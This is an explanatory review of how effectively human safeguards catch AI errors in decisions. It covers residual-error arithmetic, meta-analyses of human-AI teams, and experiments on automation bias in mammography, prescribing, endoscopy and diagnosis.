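# How much human safeguards reduce errors in AI-assisted decisions

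## What is a human safeguard, and how is its effect measured?

A human safeguard is a person, or a routine that a person follows, meant to stop an AI system's mistakes before they do harm. Examples include a radiologist who checks the findings of a scan-reading program, a benefits officer who signs off a payment calculated by software, and an operator who watches a driverless train and can halt it. Researchers and lawmakers mostly call this human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so even a diligent reviewer is ineffective if they never improve an outcome.

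### What the person does

In most experiments, a person sees AI advice and then makes the final decision. A judge might see a risk score, or a doctor a suggested diagnosis, and either can ignore it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this arrangement in more than 95% of the systems it collected from the literature.

An approver has a narrower job, which is to accept or send back finished work from the AI, such as a completed form or a match between two faces. A monitor watches the system act by itself and steps in when something goes wrong. The monitor may watch individual cases or only totals.

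The usual labels don't reliably show which job a person has. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies approval as "over the loop" and monitoring as "on the loop". *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for anyone who can choose to override an AI recommendation.

The job does determine how many cases the person really sees. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, requires that the number of outputs times the minutes needed to review each one not exceed the minutes reviewers have. Five hundred outputs a day at three minutes each take 1,500 minutes, so a reviewer with 400 minutes can properly review about 27% of them. If that reviewer catches half the errors in those outputs, they catch about 13% of all errors.

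Organisations can add procedures to any of these jobs. For a person who decides with advice, the common ones are:

- a rule that they record their own answer before the AI's appears, which is one kind of cognitive forcing (a procedure that makes people think before they can accept advice)
- an explanation of the AI's answer, or a score for its confidence
- training on the system's typical mistakes

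For an approver:

- a minimum time per item, or a checklist
- a second reviewer who works independently
- software that sends doubtful cases to the person and lets the rest through
- seeded errors, meaning known mistakes that someone plants in the work to measure how often reviewers find them

For a monitor:

- alarms that go off when some measure leaves its normal range
- logs for later audit
- rules about when to take over, and a means of stopping the system

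The lists overlap in practice, since a monitor also needs training and an approver may well see a confidence score. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent across studies.

### Why the size of the effect matters

Lawmakers already rely on human safeguards without saying how well they must work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must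 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems under the product laws in Annex I, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities. The article attaches no number to "effectively", so it is unclear whether a reviewer who catches one error in ten would meet the requirement. People who model the risk need a number, so they assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-aid programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI flags.

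### The residual error rate

When the right answers are known, each case can be sorted into one of four outcomes: the person accepts a right AI output, corrects a wrong one, accepts a wrong one, or changes a right one to a wrong one. Schoeffer and colleagues define final accuracy as the share of cases with either of the first two outcomes. The remaining share is the error rate, which can be calculated from three quantities.

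The AI error rate, e, is the share of cases in which the AI's output is wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the person replaces with a correct decision. The false override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the person replaces with a wrong decision.

Of all cases, a share e start out wrong, and a fraction 1 − d of those slip through. The remaining 1 − e start out right, and the person spoils a fraction f of them. The residual error rate, r, is the sum:

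r = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps if r is smaller than e. Putting the formula in place of r and cancelling leaves

ed > (1 − e)f

The left side is the errors the person removes, and the right side is the errors they add. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes and changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Here is the same reviewer with two different AI systems.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
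|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 cases | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer removes | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 18 | 19.6 |
| Residual error rate | 6.8% | 2.96% |
| Absolute difference | 3.2 points fewer | 0.96 points more |
| Relative change in errors | down 32% | up 48% |
| Odds ratio | 0.66 | 1.49 |
| Risk-reduction factor | 1.47 | 0.68 |

The reviewer removes about a third of the errors with the weaker AI but increases errors with the better one, because there are few mistakes to catch and many correct answers to change wrongly. A reviewer breaks even when the AI's error rate, e, equals f/(d + f), which is 3.8% for this reviewer.

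An estimate of how many final decisions are wrong needs both terms, though some authors drop the second. *Flow-by-Flow* multiplies the error probability by 1 − d, which correctly counts the errors that get past review. As an estimate of wrong final decisions, the same formula would give 1% for the better AI, when the true figure is nearly three times that.

False overrides also limit how much review can reduce errors. The risk-reduction factor is the error rate without the safeguard divided by the error rate with it, so a factor of 10 means 90% fewer errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer overrides 2% of its correct answers, the factor is only 5.6 even if the reviewer corrects every AI mistake.

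In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), which used language models rather than people as reviewers, a model reviewing its own answers detected errors at the highest rate of any condition but produced no significant gain in accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. Those rejections reduced accuracy very little, but only because the model revising the answers mostly returned the same correct answer.

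The same arithmetic gives a rough check that needs only a count of overrides and an estimate of the AI's error rate. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, a person who overrides more than twice as many outputs as the AI gets wrong must be less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the limit is 4% of outputs. A reviewer who stays below the limit can still lower accuracy, as the one in the table does by changing just under 3% of the better AI's outputs.

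### Missing errors and inventing them

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and its rate is 1 − d. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, and f measures only the cases where the rejection leads to a wrong decision. Some papers apply the words to totals instead, so that a person over-relies if they accept more outputs than the AI gets right. That usage can mislead. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its outputs. The totals match, but if every override lands on a right output, final accuracy is 40%.

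Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It is not the only cause of overreliance. A reviewer may search hard and still miss an error because nothing in the file reveals it. The distinction matters when choosing a procedure, because requiring reviewers to think first might help those who weren't searching but seems unlikely to help those who searched and had nothing to find.

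Catching more errors usually means raising more false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a problem in signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that distinguishes how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before acting. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy is to change an output only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times more likely to appear when the output is wrong than when it is right. This threshold is 9 for an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases and 49 for one that is wrong in 2%. Review helps only if d/f exceeds the same threshold. The reviewer in the table has a d/f of 25, so their review would help with the first AI but not the second.

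Part of the problem with the better AI is therefore that the reviewer intervenes too readily. On the theory's standard assumptions (bell curves of equal width), the same person could demand more evidence before overriding the AI, cut false overrides to 0.5%, and still catch 30% of the mistakes. The residual error rate with the better AI would then be 1.89%, slightly below the AI's own 2%. With the weaker AI, the same caution would raise the error rate from 6.8% to 7.4%.

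All of this assumes, for simplicity, that d and f stay fixed as e changes, but the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that reviewers' detection rate fell by more than half at the strictest security setting, where the software made the fewest false matches.

### Better than what?

A study can compare a person working with an AI to the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two does better. The choice can determine whether the combination appears to help or hurt, as in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. People with the AI were therefore 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone,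 which was the better of the two.

The same experimenters ran the same design on photographs of birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI. This is an example of complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy. Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" more loosely, for any improvement on the AI alone.

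The right baseline depends on the question. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, it is the person alone. For someone free to choose any arrangement, it is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. For a safeguard, it is the AI alone, because the claim is that the person removes some of the AI's errors, and testing that means comparing r with e. This holds even where the law forbids full automation, because review is still meant to reduce the AI's unreviewed error rate.

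Much of the literature can't support that comparison because it doesn't measure the AI alone. The latest run of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, includes 1,955 comparisons with the person alone, but only 171 of them also have a measurement of the AI alone. As with the hotel reviews, the pooled results show that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

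### Ways of stating the same result

A reviewer who lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.8% achieves an absolute reduction of 3.2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 32%. Both figures are needed to describe the effect. A drop from 1% to 0.68% is also a 32% relative reduction, but it prevents only a tenth as many errors over the same number of cases.

The absolute difference is the figure to compare with cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that, in the terms used here, makes review worthwhile if e − r is larger than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. If a review costs €1 and an error costs €50, review has to remove more than 2 percentage points of error, so a reduction of 3.2 points is enough. If an error costs €25, the threshold is 4 points, and the same review costs more than it saves.

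Relative figures also depend on whether researchers measure errors or accuracy. If the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%, errors drop by 32%, but accuracy rises from 90% to 93.2%, a relative gain of under 4%. The same experiment could therefore be reported as cutting errors by about a third or improving performance by about 4%.

The odds of an error are the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of right ones, and an odds ratio divides the odds with the safeguard by the odds without it. When errors are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, which is the ratio of error rates. In the example, the odds ratio is 0.66 and the risk ratio is 0.68. The difference is larger when errors are common. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, warn that reading an odds ratio as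 a risk ratio exaggerates the effect, and that this mistake is common in published work. In the hotel experiment, people's error rate fell from 45% to 31% when they had the AI's help, a relative reduction of 31%. The odds ratio is 0.55, which could be misread as a 45% reduction in the error rate.

Meta-analyses mostly use Hedges' g because it lets them pool studies that measured different things. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation between participants, with a correction for small samples. It can't be converted into a risk-reduction factor without knowing that standard deviation and the starting error rate. Suppose g is 0.5 and participants' error rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. The safeguard then removed 2 points of error. If the error rate started at 10%, the risk-reduction factor is 1.25, and if it started at 4%, the factor is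 2. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the same g would mean a reduction of 4 points, and both factors would change.

The spread also depends on things unrelated to the safeguard, such as how many images each participant judges. Some studies in the 2024 meta-analysis scored each participant on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500. If participants are equally skilled and their scores differ only by luck, a drop in errors from 10% to 6.8% gives a g of about 0.45 with 15 images each and about 2.6 with 500. Converting g back to a factor requires the starting error rate and the standard deviation, and it is possible only if the outcome was an error rate, which it often wasn't. The 2026 update pools speed, accuracy and creative quality, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that a common scale does not make such gains equivalent for practical decisions.

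### Review, and what gets added to review

A study of a procedure, such as an explanation or a forced pause, typically compares reviewers who have it with reviewers who don't. Because both groups are reviewing, the result may be a good estimate of what the procedure adds, but it doesn't show whether review itself was worth having.

Schoeffer and colleagues use a hypothetical to show that two kinds of explanation can produce the same accuracy while differing completely in how many AI errors reviewers catch. An AI is right in 70% of cases. Reviewers can't tell its right outputs from its wrong ones and accept half of them, so their final accuracy is 50%. Each kind of explanation raises that to 60%. The first makes reviewers suspicious, and they accept only 30% of outputs, all of them right. They catch every AI error but also overturn 57% of the right answers. The second makes reviewers trusting,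 and they accept 90% of outputs. They override only right answers, so they catch no errors. In both cases 40% of final decisions are wrong, compared with 30% if reviewers had simply accepted every output.

Review alone raises the error rate from 30% to 50%, a factor of 0.6 (the rate before divided by the rate after). Adding either explanation lowers it from 50% to 40%, a factor of 1.25. The factor for the whole arrangement is the product of the two, 0.75. Applying a published factor of 1.25 directly to the AI's 30% error rate would predict 24% errors, but the actual rate would be 40%.

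Separating the effect of review from the effect of an added procedure requires three conditions: the AI alone, review, and review with the procedure. The AI-alone condition is easy to measure by scoring the AI's outputs against the right answers. The person-alone baseline is harder to obtain. Some experimenters ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which also reveals who changed their mind after seeing the advice. But recording an answer first is itself one of the procedures under study, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that it may anchor people to their first guess and that many real decisions include no such step. A catch rate from such an experiment therefore describes review with a forcing procedure already in place.

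## Does adding a person to an AI lower the error rate on average?

The broadest evidence comes from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The right baseline for a safeguard is the AI alone, and adding a person to it brought a modest average gain that can't be distinguished from zero.

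### What went into the pool

Vaccaro and colleagues registered their plan in advance, then searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment in which people and an AI worked on a task together. It also had to report performance for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together, with enough detail to calculate an effect size. When numbers were missing, the team wrote to the authors. If nobody replied and the result appeared only in a chart, they used software to measure it from the chart.

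Seventy-four papers qualified, reporting 106 experiments. These experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of the AI or measured several outcomes. Effects from the same experiment often share a control group, and the team's statistical model accounts for that.

The pool mostly covers people who make decisions with advice from an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, later coded the study design behind each of the 370 effects. All of the effects came from laboratory or online settings. Only two involved a system that would act on its own solution unless the person vetoed it, so the pool provides almost no evidence about people who monitor an AI. In 114, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so nearly a third of the pool already includes a simple forcing procedure.

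### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

Against people alone, the pooled effect was g = 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.74. Against the better of the two alone, it was g = −0.23, with an interval of −0.39 to −0.07. (By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

Both results can be true because the pair's error rate often falls between the person's and the AI's. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people were wrong 45% of the time alone and 31% with the AI, while the AI alone was wrong 27% of the time. Relative to the AI alone, the risk-reduction factor was 0.87. The bird-photograph version used the same interface and participant pool and an equally accurate AI, but the pair was wrong in only 10% of cases, a factor of 2.7.

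Neither headline figure compares the human-AI pair with the AI alone. That comparison is in the paper's supplement, where the pooled effect is g = 0.30, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.62. In the supplement's 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, adding a person raised accuracy above the AI's own in 165 and lowered it in 150.

### When the person helps

The strongest predictor was whether the person or the AI did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.65). When the AI was better, which was true of 249 of the 370 effects, adding a person to it made the results worse on average (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37).

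On average, combining a person with an AI helps when the person is the stronger partner and hurts when the AI is, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. But a person who is weaker than the AI overall can still help if given the right cases. In one of the 106 pooled experiments, people classified 67% of images correctly and an AI 75%. Together they reached 84%, because the software handled the images on which it was predicted to do better and gave people the rest. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this.

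The effect also varied by type of task. For decision tasks, in which participants chose among options or gave a number, the effect compared with the better of the person or the AI alone was −0.27 (interval −0.44 to −0.10). For creation tasks, such as writing text or code, it was 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The creation estimate is based on only 34 effects and could be zero, though the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks contain more routine work that an AI can take over while the person supplies the ideas.

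Reviewing an AI's output is usually closer to a decision task, since the reviewer either accepts an answer or changes it. The loss was even larger for tasks with a yes-or-no answer, at −0.53. But the differences between task types may partly reflect the relative skill of the person and the AI. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the AI far outperformed people on decision tasks but performed about as well as they did on creation tasks.

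The average also rose by year of publication, from −0.56 for 2020 and −0.47 for 2021 to 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that the studies from 2022–23 show no overall effect in either direction. Researchers may have been learning to design better combinations, but newer studies of generative AI again show a loss. Showing participants an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference in the 2024 pool.

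### Why the average is a poor forecast

The interval of −0.39 to −0.07 describes uncertainty about the average across settings. The next hospital or benefits office should expect its own result to fall within a much wider range.

Vaccaro and colleagues report that 97.7% of the variation in the main comparison is not due to sampling error. They estimate that the true effects have a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95% of settings would fall between roughly −2.4 and 1.9. In about four in ten settings, the human-AI pair would beat both the person alone and the AI alone, even though on average it does worse than the better of the two.

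The effects vary even more when the comparison is with the AI alone. The same calculation gives a range of about −3.8 to 4.4, with a gain in 56% of settings, so the average is little help in predicting whether review would help or hurt in a particular workplace. Knowing that the AI performs better than the person improves the forecast, but about a third of those settings would still show a gain.

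Some of this spread comes from the use of g, but results in ordinary units can be just as hard to apply. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled two studies that scored clinicians on diagnosis and management. Clinicians with a language model scored an average of 4.9 percentage points higher than those without, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 9.1. The prediction interval, which estimates the result in a new setting, ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better. A hospital that read only the average would expect a dependable gain, although a prediction interval based on two studies is almost always very wide.

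In a risk model, a pooled effect can't replace a local measurement. The bird and hotel-review experiments had the same AI accuracy and almost the same design, but their risk-reduction factors fell on opposite sides of 1.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no way to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice and judged a median of 30 cases. Most never found out whether their answers were right. Under those conditions, a reviewer can't discover that the AI tends to fail on, say, blurred images.

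To test the idea, they compared studies that gave outcome feedback (the correct answer after a case) with studies that didn't. Without feedback, the effect against the better of the two was −0.17 (95% credible interval −0.37 to 0.00). With feedback, it was 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). They estimate the difference at 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) and call the evidence tentative. The difference was larger among studies that also showed explanations, at 0.60 (0 to 0.94).

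Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback. None randomly assigned which participants received it, so the difference could come from the tasks, participants or AI systems. Only three tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

At least 36 of the 98 effects with feedback come from a single 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) re-analysed those experiments, which include 1,621 people and 65,840 answers, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. The gains came almost entirely from people deferring to the AI when it was right. On every item the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Participants achieved only 21–38% of the improvement available to someone who always knew which answer to pick.

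So even with feedback, these participants did not become good at catching errors. Feedback can also improve accuracy by teaching people to accept a good AI's answers, which lowers the false override rate without raising the catch rate. A higher g in the studies with feedback could therefore come from more caught errors or fewer false overrides.

The argument by Berger and colleagues is still a good reason to run better experiments, particularly for jobs in which people soon learn whether they were right. It is less clear that the existing experiments are unrepresentative, because many reviewers get little or no prompt feedback. A benefits officer may never hear which approved claims were wrong, and a radiologist may wait months to learn about a missed tumour. Studies without feedback may resemble these jobs more closely than studies with it.

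### Newer estimates

The October 2026 run of the update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 pool, but its results are similar. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

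AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update. A second AI agent checked a sample of 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. A bigger weakness is that the −0.35 comes from 54 experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different kinds of tasks from those who don't. Arrangements that divided the work between person and AI again did better, although the comparison is exploratory.

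The pattern is similar in medicine. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Wang and colleagues also found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

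The main experiment by Riedl and Weidmann is an exception. It used data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models from 2024. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16. People with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

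In a conversation, a person can question an answer, supply a missing step or ask for another attempt, which a reviewer who sees only a finished verdict cannot do. The result is therefore encouraging for people who work through a problem with an AI, but it is weaker evidence about people who approve its output.

### When the AI is far more accurate

In the examples above, the AI was right between 39% and 75% of the time. Organisations often want human review for systems that are much more accurate, which leaves the reviewer far less room for mistakes. If an AI is right 73% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors could wrongly change up to 18% of its correct answers before review raised the error rate. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit for the same reviewer is 0.5%. At 99.9%, it is 0.05%, or one correct answer in 2,000.

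Catching half of the errors also becomes harder as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI gets better.

Meanwhile, human-AI teams will look better and better compared with people working alone. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone will score 99% by accepting every output from an AI that is right 99% of the time. An experiment would record a gain of 19 percentage points from human-AI collaboration, although the person had removed none of the AI's errors.

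Average accuracy may be a poor measure of human review where rare failures do serious harm. In *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's file of referees' comments on the 2024 meta-analysis, one referee argues that people stay involved in high-stakes work because of such failures. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system, so a reviewer who prevents those failures may be worth having even if average performance falls. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the published paper and suggest weighting errors by the severity of their consequences.

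Suppose, for example, that an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Four of those errors are severe and cause 1,000 units of harm each, and the other 96 cause 1 unit each. A reviewer corrects half of each kind but also spoils 2% of the correct answers, adding 198 minor errors. The number of errors rises from 100 to 248, but the total harm falls from 4,096 units to 2,246. If just two of the reviewer's 198 errors were severe, the total would be 4,244 units, more than without review.

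## How often do people catch an AI's mistakes?

People caught between a fifth and a half of an AI's mistakes in most experiments that measured this. To measure a catch rate, researchers need cases in which they know the AI is wrong. They either plant errors in its output or pick cases it got wrong by itself, then count how many of those cases people get right.

A catch rate may be low because the AI misled people or because they would have gotten the same cases wrong anyway. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with people who work without the AI, and some of the best-known experiments don't include one.

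### Earlier experiments

Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias in 2012, and Goddard's thesis gives the figures behind it. Four of the 74 studies allowed a comparison between clinicians who received wrong computer advice and clinicians who worked without it. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the advice and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26, with a 95% interval of 1.11 to 1.44, so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. Most of the wrong decisions would probably have happened anyway. (One of the four studies compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones, which isn't quite a test of advice, but its result was close to the others.)

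Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for them. For three patients, the software raised an alert about the dangerous drug. For another three, it raised an alert only about a safe drug. For the last three, it raised no alerts. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could check any drug in a standard reference.

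Without alerts, students missed 49% of the dangerous drugs. With the software, they missed 8% when it correctly flagged the drug and 78% when it failed to, so they caught 22% of the dangerous drugs that the software missed. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of cases when the software wrongly flagged it, compared with 7% without alerts.

The difference between correct and failed alerts was almost 70 percentage points, of which only 29 were harm from the failures and the other 41 were the benefit of correct alerts.

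In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

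The abstract compares radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions but gives no results for reading without suggestions. The 37-point fall among the most experienced radiologists therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Accepting every suggestion from the supposed AI in the main set would have produced errors in 30% of cases. At the reported rates, very experienced radiologists were wrong in about 29% of cases and inexperienced ones in about 38%.

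### Would people have missed the error anyway?

In a newer mammography experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with a commercial AI system six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 mammograms without cancer.

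On the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The AI's failure to mark these cancers therefore led readers to miss many that they would have found by themselves. Eye-tracking also showed that readers fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often.

Readers did better with the AI on its false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of those mammograms with it and 21% without it, even though it had marked something suspicious on every one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but two did with the AI. The AI had marked three places and scored none of them above 35%, so the low scores may have reassured readers. Because everyone read without the AI first, some of the change in either direction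 could also come from having seen the cases before.

The researchers suggest that AI developers focus on reducing missed cancers because readers may dismiss false alarms. That seems sensible, but readers did not dismiss 61% of the false alarms.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists worked with and without an AI to judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet can become cancerous. The AI was wrong in 154 of 1,034 decisions. In 70 of those, the endoscopist was right without the AI. With it, they stayed right in 50 and switched to the wrong answer in 20. In the other 84, the endoscopist was wrong without the AI and became right with it in only five.

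When the AI was wrong, endoscopists still made the correct decision in 55 of 154 cases, a catch rate of 36%. The AI seems to have influenced 20 of their 99 errors. They also made the other 79 when working without the AI.

The same endoscopists were wrong in 165 of the 880 decisions in which the AI was right. In 154 of those, they had been wrong without the AI and did not change their answer after seeing its advice. They therefore made more errors by ignoring correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. The endoscopists were wrong in 31% of decisions without the AI and 26% with it, while the AI alone was wrong in 15%.

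A simulated primary-care study directly tested how often doctors make the same mistake as an AI when they can't see its diagnoses. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients. In 140 consultations, an AI listened and displayed likely diagnoses as the doctor and patient talked. In the other 120, the AI produced diagnoses but the doctor couldn't see them.

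The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of these (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. When the suggestion was hidden, doctors made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 cases (40%), so doctors in the first group would probably have made many of their matching errors without the AI's advice. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the rate of matching errors was 17 percentage points higher when doctors could see the suggestion, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so the difference could be due to chance.

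Doctors can avoid the AI's mistake and still reach the wrong diagnosis. When they could see the AI's suggestions, they put the correct diagnosis first in 79 consultations, and in 73 of these they agreed with a correct suggestion. That leaves six correct first diagnoses among the 51 cases where the AI was wrong, a catch rate of about 12%. When the suggestions were hidden from doctors, the same subtraction gives 14 of 47, or 30%.

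These rates come from cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty, and the doctors had no tests or reference works. Doctors could also list up to three diagnoses, and on that more generous measure, the AI raised their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

### Training and feedback

Doctors might catch more errors if they understood how these systems fail. For their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians were offered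 error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three assessors who didn't know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower after adjustment, with an interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case.

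The trial shows that wrong advice can make doctors with this training perform worse. It can't show whether the training helped, because no untrained group took part. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so, as with the mammograms, the difference is between doctors given good advice and doctors given bad advice.

The physicians who received only error-free recommendations gave the correct top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group got about 62% of the altered cases right, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. Either figure would be high compared with other studies. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could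 not have been misled by advice they never read.

Sánchez's (2026) critical review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, includes this trial and both mammography experiments. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is a fair reason not to treat any of these catch rates as fixed.

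*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave 223 physicians feedback after every case, and most still failed to see that the AI was wrong. This finding counts against the hope, which Berger and colleagues share, that people will learn to distrust a faulty system if they see the results of their decisions.

Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had.

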